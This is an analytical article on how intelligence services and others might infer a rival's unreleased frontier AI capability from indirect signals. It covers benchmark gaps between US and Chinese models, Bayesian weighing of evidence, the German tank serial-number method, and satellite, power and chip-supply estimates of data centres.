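# Inferring a rival's hidden AI capability from indirect economic and societal signals

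## What a hidden AI capability is, and the argument that it would show

A state or a company may have an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is much stronger than anything it has shown in public. Rivals who suspect this usually cannot test the system or question the people who built it. They can look for indirect signs, such as purchases of chips and electricity, researchers who stop publishing, scientific results that are hard to explain, and changes in prices, official statistics, schools, hospitals and trade. Inferring a hidden capability from these signs is mainly a problem for intelligence services, though companies and regulators face versions of it. Much of the evidence on how well such inferences work comes from older secret programmes in nuclear weapons, biological weapons and codebreaking.

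Policy already depends on the answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, has argued that the United States can slow its AI development only by as much as its companies lead China's, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian described asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A hidden Chinese model would make the lead smaller than it looks. Mistakenly believing in one would also do harm, by ruling out a slowdown that was in fact safe.

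### The gap between public models

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or do a task. Both steps use compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its owner has published the weights. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private and, at most, sells access over the internet.

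Outsiders can test either kind once it is on offer, so a released model sets a lower bound on what its owner can do. Published comparisons of the United States and China compare these lower bounds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models rather like students sitting an exam. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

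σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty using 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model it tested in April 2026, had reached a level that a US model reached about eight months earlier. The benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported implied a gap of about two months.

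Much of that disagreement probably arises because developers could have seen the questions on some tests but not others. An analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026), found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on tests with published questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Even the lower bound is therefore uncertain, because a developer can train towards a known test, perhaps without meaning to. The Beijing company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall level close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

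Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In October Bloomberg Intelligence compared models on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That gap doesn't show how many months behind DeepSeek is, and a single benchmark is weak evidence for a claim about two countries. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the lag at up to nine months. On the broader index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although the firm had recently changed its method in a way that somewhat lowered Chinese models' relative standing. Rankings also change quickly. An earlier Kimi model ranked third in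 the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

The gap is steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The public evidence at the end of 2026 suggests a gap of seven to nine months, when most weight is given to tests that developers could not have prepared for.

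### Models that outsiders cannot test

None of these figures covers unreleased models. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 compares the two countries' most capable "publicly released" models, and a chart built on public testing cannot include others. Carlos Perez, an analyst at the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China runs models it has not made public, that outsiders have "limited visibility" into them, and that the real gap may be smaller or larger than the public one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) listed China's progress towards frontier models (the most capable of their time) among the biggest unknowns in AI security.

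A little arithmetic shows what a hidden model would have to be like to overturn the public picture. Let *g* be the visible gap in months, *u* the lead of the best unreleased US model over the best public US model, and *c* the same lead on the Chinese side. The real gap is then

*g* + *u* − *c*.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported six months of safety research and revision before it released GPT-4, which gives a rough value for *u*. That is one old case, and the interval may be quite different now. If *u* is six months and *g* is eight, a secret Chinese model would have to be 14 months ahead of every public Chinese model just to draw level. The benchmark data do not rule out such a lead, but it is a much stronger claim than that China has unreleased models, which is almost certainly true.

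Two American examples give some idea of what an unreleased lead looks like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and it did not plan to release that model for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, treats this as a typical case of internal systems being well ahead of public ones. Anthropic's Mythos is a later example. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the company used Mythos widely in-house during the later stages of its development and, before releasing it, published benchmark results showing a leap in its ability to attack computer systems.

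CAISI's tests measured that leap. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57, compared with 38 for the public Claude Opus 4.8 and 41 for OpenAI's public GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on another set of hacking challenges, 71 to 66. A model that its developer holds back may thus be far ahead of public models in one kind of work and level with them or behind in another.

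Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, without public release. Charnock and colleagues define it more broadly, to include any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research or the upkeep of training systems, even if customers can use the same model. Their definition suits a study of safety inside laboratories, but the narrower one is more useful for detection, since rivals can buy and test whatever customers can buy. Internal deployment may be brief, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may keep a model in-house for its entire lifetime.

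It is uncertain whether developers will hold back more in future. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, 20 participants gave a clear answer on what laboratories would do with models that can carry out AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant described a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models trained to imitate it. Others said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about results work against secrecy.

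### What an owner can hide

Capability here means what an AI system can do when its owner uses it fully, not just what the owner has shown. A capability is hidden if the owner keeps its existence or level from outsiders. An owner can hide a project's existence, its location, the system's capability, or how the system is used, and can hide some of these without hiding all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to build advanced models, but outsiders are unsure how good the unreleased ones are and what work they do. A government running the kind of project that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares to a secret Manhattan Project would try to hide all four.

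An observer can also learn one of them without the others. A satellite photograph may show where a data centre is, but not whether the machines inside are training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather. An observer may also discover a capability from a remarkable piece of software without learning where the machines are.

Some evidence bears on the capability directly. For example, CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. Inspectors can also visit a site, a spy can steal a document, or an employee can describe what the system did. Companies sometimes grant outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues mention that a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A rival can't expect such access, so without an inside source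 it must infer the capability from its effects.

A trace is any observable effect of having, building or using a capability. Input traces come from building or running the system, and include chips, power, money and staff. Output traces come from using it, and include new products, higher productivity or a change in the style of published texts. After an observer sees a trace, the next step is attribution, which means showing that the rival's AI, and not something else, caused it. The detection lag is the time from a chosen starting point until an observer has a justified belief that the capability exists. The starting point needs to be stated because it changes the result. If an agency identifies a project five years after the decision to begin it and one year after the system first works, the lag is five years counted from the decision, or one year counted from when the system first works.

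### The argument in four premises

The case for indirect detection rests on a simple thought. A capability worth hiding is worth using, and large-scale use changes things that other people can see. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Building or using a strong hidden capability leaves traces.
2. The traces reach observers.
3. Observers can attribute the traces to the rival's AI.
4. They do so before the rival has used the advantage.

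Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) touch on this reasoning in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how states might check each other's compliance with AI rules. They accept that economic, scientific or military effects could reveal an AI deployment that breaks an agreement, but they count such open-source information only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as whistleblower programmes and monitoring devices on chips. Their doubts concern the last three premises. The argument fails if any premise does, so it is weaker than it sounds. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole argument a chance of about 41 per cent.

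A strong capability would leave few traces if it took few resources to develop. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He cites an investigation of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that do well in small experiments work less well than expected at large scale, and finding out which ones hold up takes far more computing power. The premise that a capability would leave traces is therefore safer for a project at the frontier than for a small team with a clever idea. An owner who built a system and held it in reserve would leave input traces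 but no output traces.

Traces may also exist but stay inside the developer's organisation. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive on average. Outsiders know this because the company published it, and another developer could have had the same gain without announcing it. Baker and colleagues point out that effects on the wider society may come late if a developer uses its model within one organisation, for instance on AI research. Physical traces are harder to hide, though *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that observers could not fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility, even one with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

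Attribution is difficult because other causes can produce the same effects. Baker and colleagues doubt that observers could quickly tell whether an economic, scientific or military advance came from forbidden AI, permitted AI or ordinary progress. Open-weight models make this harder. If a Chinese drug company suddenly doubled its output of promising compounds, it might have a secret model, or it might have made good use of one that anybody can download. Observers' expectations also affect how they interpret the evidence, and those who expect to find a hidden capability have had plenty to point to since the surprise over DeepSeek in January 2025. Qian argues that American fears of a Chinese "secret advantage" have persisted through a year of tests showing China behind, partly because people mistake official ambitions for achievements and resources such as electricity for usable capability.

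How soon a hidden capability shows depends on what its owner uses it for. The Cipher Brief notes that armed forces need years to absorb AI and turn it into a battlefield advantage, and that slow build-up would give observers time to notice. They would have less warning if the owner used the capability for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of everything a company later releases, because it shapes which systems will exist and when. A laboratory can set its best model to work on the next one immediately, without finding customers or training soldiers, and its lead could grow for some time before it affected the outside economy.

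## How much one indirect signal proves

Observers who want early warning of a hidden capability will often have only one or two signals to judge from. How much a signal should change their estimate depends on how probable the capability seemed beforehand (the base rate) and on how much more often the signal appears when the capability exists than when it does not. Bayes' rule combines these two quantities into an updated probability.

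### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 5 per cent means 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. When a signal arrives,

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the capability exists, divided by its probability if it does not. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried the rule on its own problems during the Cold War. One of its analysts, Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gave the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

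Suppose outsiders give a rival laboratory a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden capability, and its best-known researchers then stop publishing. Suppose too that this would happen at 40 per cent of laboratories with such a capability and at 10 per cent of those without. The signal is four times as likely if the laboratory has the capability, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19 and the probability rises to 4/23, or about 17 per cent. The probability is still low because most laboratories in this position would not have the capability. Of 1,000 such laboratories, 50 would have it, and researchers would stop publishing at 20 of those and at 95 of the other 950.

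If the laboratory also orders far more electrical equipment than its known data centres need, and this signal has a ratio of 3, the odds become 12 to 19. That is a probability of about 39 per cent, so the capability is still less likely than not, even after two fairly good signals.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the capability exists, seeing one signal wouldn't change the probability of the other. A second newspaper story that relies on the first has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 17 per cent however many papers run it.

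Most real cases fall somewhere in between. A laboratory that took on ordinary military work might both silence its staff and buy equipment, without unusual AI. If, among laboratories without unusual AI, this makes the equipment order twice as common in those that have gone quiet as in the group overall, the second ratio drops from 3 to 1.5, and the final probability from 39 per cent to 24. Zlotnick noted that this is easy to miss, because two signals can be independent under one hypothesis and linked under the other.

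### Signals with innocent causes

How often a signal would appear without the hidden capability usually matters more than how well it fits the capability, though analysts tend to ask about the fit. A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability if the rival has the capability divided by its probability if the rival doesn't. The first probability can't exceed 1, so a signal that would appear a quarter of the time without the capability can't have a ratio above 4.

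For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw a steady load of roughly 10 megawatts (MW), which stands out in a utility's records because most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But *How to Catch a GPU* lists other sources of such loads, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, large hospitals, university campuses and 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. An analyst would find such loads in any industrial region whether or not a secret cluster existed, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly warn that some methods of sensing what lies underground may not distinguish a data centre from other buried construction.

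A more specific signal is stronger evidence. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres and needs cooling towers, and US survey figures in *How to Catch a GPU* show that only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A tower on a small building could therefore have a likelihood ratio of around 33. Even that would only justify a closer look. If one small building in 100,000 housed a secret cluster, seeing a tower would raise the chance for a particular building to about 1 in 3,000. A cluster of 100 chips can be cooled by the packaged air-conditioning units found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings, so seeing those units would have a ratio of at most 2.3.

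Innocent explanations can also become more likely as a crisis develops. Zlotnick imagined a large country threatening a small neighbour and then moving troops to the border. An analyst who had already seen the threats and propaganda would have narrowed "no invasion" down to "extreme pressure without invasion". Troop movements are almost as likely under that hypothesis as under invasion, so the ratio is close to 1, even though the troops look like strong evidence of invasion in hindsight. Similarly, once everybody accepts that a rival is spending heavily on AI and guarding its work, further spending and secrecy may be weak evidence of whether it has succeeded.

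Direct evidence differs from circumstantial evidence partly because it leaves fewer innocent explanations. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a US study of how to verify limits on nuclear arms, counts the discovery of an undeclared weapon as direct evidence. Doctored records, or physical measurements that imply more plutonium than a state has declared, are circumstantial because they suggest that weapons exist somewhere without locating them. Even if inspectors found a weapon, the state could say that it had just moved the weapon and not yet updated its list. The study therefore favours tagging every declared weapon, so that an untagged weapon has no innocent explanation. For a hidden AI system, running the model would be the closest equivalent to direct evidence. Researchers' silence and equipment orders are circumstantial,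 and it would take several independent signals of that kind to provide evidence as strong as running the model.

### When a search finds nothing

The same rule applies when observers look and see nothing. Suppose they would notice a real programme 60 per cent of the time and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if there were none. The probability of seeing nothing is then 40 per cent if the programme exists and 90 per cent if it does not. The ratio is 4/9, which lowers the odds from 1:19 to 4:171 and the probability from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. An alarm, with a ratio of 6, would have raised the probability to 24 per cent.

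"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false in this case, if evidence means anything that ought to change a probability. The saying is right that an empty search is not proof. It is also right when nobody has really searched, because an observer who is no likelier to raise an alarm over a real programme than over an imaginary one learns nothing from silence. In general the ratio for seeing nothing is

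(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*),

where *d* is the chance of an alarm if the programme exists and *f* the chance of one if it does not. Good concealment pushes *d* down towards *f* and the ratio up towards 1. It can excuse the lack of evidence, but it can't turn that lack into a point in the hypothesis's favour.

Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a vast military complex under construction near Beijing could hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, and adds that a secret programme would conceal any. That is reasonable, and it keeps the lack of evidence from counting heavily against his suggestion, but the suggestion still needs other evidence to support it.

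When a laboratory's researchers stop publishing, the probability that it has a hidden AI capability rises, because laboratories without a secret normally publish.

How much an empty search proves also depends on the size of the target. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In tests it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. An empty search with this program would be strong evidence against a large, undisguised site but no evidence against a small one.

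The National Research Council gives a nuclear example in which a state holds 100 tons of bomb material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons. If the state leaves 0.4 tons out of its declaration, it has a 94 per cent chance of passing the audit. On the same assumptions, 2 tons would go undetected about half the time and 4 tons about 2 per cent of the time. If the estimated chance of a hidden stock was 5 per cent before the audit, a pass should lower it to 4.8 per cent for a stock of 0.4 tons, 2.6 per cent for 2 tons and 0.1 per cent for 4 tons.

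South Africa's case shows the limits of a search even when the government cooperates. After the country announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, international inspectors recalculated the daily output of its enrichment plant from the original records, measured samples of waste and interviewed former staff. They found no sign of missing uranium, but their margin of error was just under 25 kilograms, about the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a first weapon.

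The calculation should also include signals that did not appear. An analyst might check for ten independent signs, each with the 40 and 10 per cent chances given above for researchers going quiet. If only one appears, the combined ratio is about 0.1, and the probability falls from 5 per cent to roughly 0.5 per cent. An analyst who reported only that sign would have put the probability at 17 per cent. A search that finds nothing also goes out of date, since a programme may have begun after it.

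### Counting German tanks

Traces can show how much of something a rival has, as well as whether it has it at all. The best-known case comes from the Second World War, when Allied estimates of German arms production were poor. According to *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947), secret reports and interrogations contradicted one another so badly that an analyst could find support for any output figure at any plant, and so chose whatever seemed reasonable. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment instead, first on tyres and later on tanks.

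German manufacturers numbered their products in sequence. If the Allies hold *k* tanks and the largest serial number among them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains why. The *k* numbers seen divide the range from 1 to *m*, the largest of them, into *k* gaps, which together contain the *m* − *k* unseen numbers. The average gap is therefore *m*/*k* − 1. The true total is probably larger than *m*, and the natural guess is that it is larger by one average gap.

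Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives an example with a sample of 15 tanks, where the largest serial number is 242. The average gap between serial numbers is about 15, and adding that to 242 gives an estimate of 257 tanks, against a true figure of 271. The sample also gives a range. If there were *N* tanks, the chance of all 15 numbers being 242 or lower would be roughly (242/*N*)¹⁵, which drops below 5 per cent once *N* passes about 295 and is small enough at 1,000 to rule that total out.

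Analysts could turn totals into monthly output by also working out the dates of manufacture. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) reproduces the wartime estimates alongside the records that the Allies obtained after the war.

| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
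| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 per cent too high for the first month, 10 per cent too low for the second and 4 per cent too low for the third. Conventional intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times the true figure. But the work on markings didn't start until 1943, so the serial-number estimate for June 1940 arrived at least two and a half years late.

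The formula assumes that numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, and that the Allies are equally likely to capture any tank. When the starting number is unknown, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, estimate *N* from the spread *s* between the smallest and largest observed numbers: *N* = *s*(1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) covers production at more than one factory.

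The wartime analysts had to work with messier data. Different tank models never shared a block of 100 chassis numbers, so each change of model left some numbers unused. Gearbox numbers were more useful because they mostly ran without gaps. The tyre sample was skewed because many of the tyres came from aircraft shot down over Britain. Aircraft tyres made up 15 per cent of German output but almost 60 per cent of the sample, so the analysts had to treat them separately from truck tyres. They could correct for the skew only because they knew how the sample had reached them.

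### What could stand in for serial numbers

An AI equivalent would need to be a count that a rival routinely produces and outsiders can sample. Chips come closest. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves something like a million unaccounted for and puts a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. This method is closer to the nuclear audit than to the tank formula, and it shares the audit's weakness that a small percentage error in a large total is still a large amount. A million chips is ten times the number in the 100,000-chip facility that observers already struggle to rule out.

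Analysts can also estimate the size of a site from its equipment. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put one data centre in Nebraska at 237 MW and the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s, using satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, regulatory filings and the supply of chips. Ruggles and Brodie describe a similar way of estimating a German tyre factory's capacity. The number moulded into each tyre showed how many moulds the factory had, and British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce in a day.

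But the tank analysts were counting the thing they wanted to know about, whereas chips are only an input. Epoch AI itself warns, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Two rivals with the same chips could have very different models, and models have no serial numbers that show how capable they are. German firms also marked their goods for quality control and spare parts, without trying to hide output from an enemy, and the owner of a secret AI programme would probably be more careful.

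### If the numbers are guesses

Every figure in the laboratory example is invented. No one has a record of earlier hidden AI breakthroughs from which to take a base rate, or knows how often such a breakthrough makes researchers go quiet. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes CIA analysts' own use of Bayes' rule, reports "many limitations" and says that the most complex project, on the Middle East, gave the least satisfying results. Zlotnick pointed out that an analyst who thinks a hypothesis far-fetched will also distrust the reports that support it, as some did when Cuban refugees described seeing missiles in 1962. The low base rate then affects the answer twice, first as the starting estimate and again through the weight the analyst gives the reports.

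Zlotnick replied that analysts disagree just as much when they write "likely" or "possibly", but the disagreement is harder to see. He wrote that psychologists' findings also seemed to show that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at adding them up, so it makes sense to leave the adding to arithmetic. *Theorem for Prediction* describes one such experiment, in which students gave odds after each draw of a poker chip and researchers compared them with the odds calculated using the rule.

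People dispute the inputs to this calculation, not the arithmetic, so a range is more honest than a single figure. With a base rate of 1 to 20 per cent and a ratio of 2 to 8, one signal leaves the probability between 2 and 67 per cent. That range is too wide to decide much, but it shows that a government needs more evidence before it acts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members had differing intuitions about covert projects, also gives its estimates as ranges. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the group's 80 per cent range for how much of the world's AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before an international agreement. That range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

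The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the base rate behind someone's conclusion. If they conclude from a signal with a ratio of 4 that the capability probably exists, they must have started from a base rate above 20 per cent, and colleagues can ask why. Reaching even odds takes a combined ratio of 19 from a base rate of 5 per cent, and 99 from a base rate of 1 per cent.

Ranges give less protection against innocent causes that nobody has thought of, which are a particular danger with a new technology. One precaution is to set aside some probability for them. If an analyst allows a 5 per cent chance that some unlisted cause would produce the signal, the signal's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. A single signal could then not raise a prior probability of 5 per cent much above a half.

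## Traces of building: chips, power, buildings and money

A frontier AI system requires chips, electricity, cooling, buildings and money, and outsiders can look for traces of each. These traces are easier to interpret than most other signs of a hidden capability because a given number of chips needs a predictable amount of power and gives off a predictable amount of heat.

### What shows from above

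Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for in a satellite photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that takes power from the grid. An ordinary data centre is harder to rule out because it has the same features on a smaller scale.

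Epoch AI counts the fans, measures them, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the power available to the computers and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Multiplying by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, gives the power of the whole site. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

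Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had other figures for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of them, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Epoch AI expects four out of five IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

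The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what satellite images add to companies' own statements. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, power estimates based on cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The study concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding new sites or determining what happens inside a finished one.

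Heat can show whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses infrared drone footage, which measures surface temperature, to date the start of operations. Any hot industrial process could produce a similar reading, so the method works best on a building analysts already know is a data centre. Ordinary photographs can also help, because spinning fans appear as coloured smears and working cooling towers give off vapour.

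Permits give earlier notice than photographs. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US developers usually need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Analysts use the generators' total capacity to estimate the site's planned power. If the estimate doesn't match the finished site, the usual innocent reason is that plans changed. Some of the largest sites also now have far less backup power than their full load. Gas turbines for on-site generation need permits too, and they are visible from the air. At Colossus, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. A developer may install turbines only because the grid connection is late.

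Electricity records show how much power a site actually uses. A steady load is weak evidence of an AI data centre, because smelters and chemical plants also draw power day and night. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, so consumption understates what a site could do. An outside government would need access to the utility's records. National electricity figures are too coarse to find one site, but they can be used to check an estimate of overall growth.

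Construction gives observers some warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Outsiders must partly guess when a finished building will start operating, since they don't see the servers go in. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to a working data centre in its study of US sites, and three months at one Chinese site.

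### From power to computing power

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need nearly 130 megawatts before cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar figure, about 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips. Newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts compare sites by converting every chip into the number of H100s that could do as many calculations per second.

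Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site, at about 946 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent as much computing power as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the Huawei site 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have around 1.16 million. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a second site in Inner Mongolia.

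| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 | about 1,160,000 | about 80 |
| Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 180 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 210 |

The work of 100,000 H100s needs about 80 MW instead of 130 with current Nvidia chips, and around 200 MW with Huawei's. An analyst who measured a Chinese site's power perfectly but did not know whether it held Huawei chips or smuggled Blackwells could misjudge its computing power by a factor of about 2.5, a bigger error than the cooling model usually produces.

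The power needed for a fixed capability also falls over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site doubles every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten. Computing power per watt at the largest sites must therefore be growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Better training methods matter more. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If both trends hold, the power needed after *t* years is

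P(*t*) = P(0) ÷ (1.4 × 3)ᵗ.

A system that needed 130 MW would need about 31 MW a year later and 7 MW after two years. At 7 MW, its site would be smaller than any that the image-search program in *How to Catch a GPU* found in tests. The four sites the program missed were smaller still, at 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

The calculation assumes the owner has the newest chips and methods. With no improvement in chips, the figure after two years is 14 MW. The calculation also holds capability constant, while the best systems keep improving and the largest sites behind them keep growing. A rival could hide a system that matches the best of two years ago much more easily than one that beats today's best. The conversion into H100s counts arithmetic but leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its arithmetic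 capacity grew 2.6 times. A count of H100-equivalents may therefore understate how much an owner can do with a finished model.

### How far this works in China

According to 404 Media, Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. A year later it covered an estimated 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79. Most of the sites are in the United States, and only three of the 86 listed in September 2026 were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. It is therefore not unusual for a large Chinese data centre to be missing from the database.

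The method works reasonably well for known sites. At Horinger, photographs show land clearing in October 2023 and a first building in operation by June 2025, 20 months later. One of the three zones lacks the cooling that AI work would need, so Epoch AI leaves it out. A local government notice about a completed building helped date the next stage. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Horinger's computing power from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Chinese developers often put substations inside buildings, which removes one of the three visible features, and Epoch AI has fewer permits to draw on for sites outside the United States. It names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a possible owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab, but marks both as speculative.

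### Orders, payments and shipments

Paper records can reveal purchases that photographs would miss. Baker and colleagues suggest asking data-centre suppliers, who sell many specialised parts besides chips, about their orders. An unexplained pattern of orders may point to an undeclared site, although most such orders will come from ordinary cloud companies. Some buyers publish their purchases. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, but 56 chips are enough for normal university research and far too few to train a frontier model.

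*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, examined 338 organisations that won AI-related military contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies or universities that reported no state ownership, so an observer who followed only the established defence companies would miss most of the suppliers. The contracts show what the armed forces are buying, but they are weak evidence of a secret frontier project because any modern army buys software.

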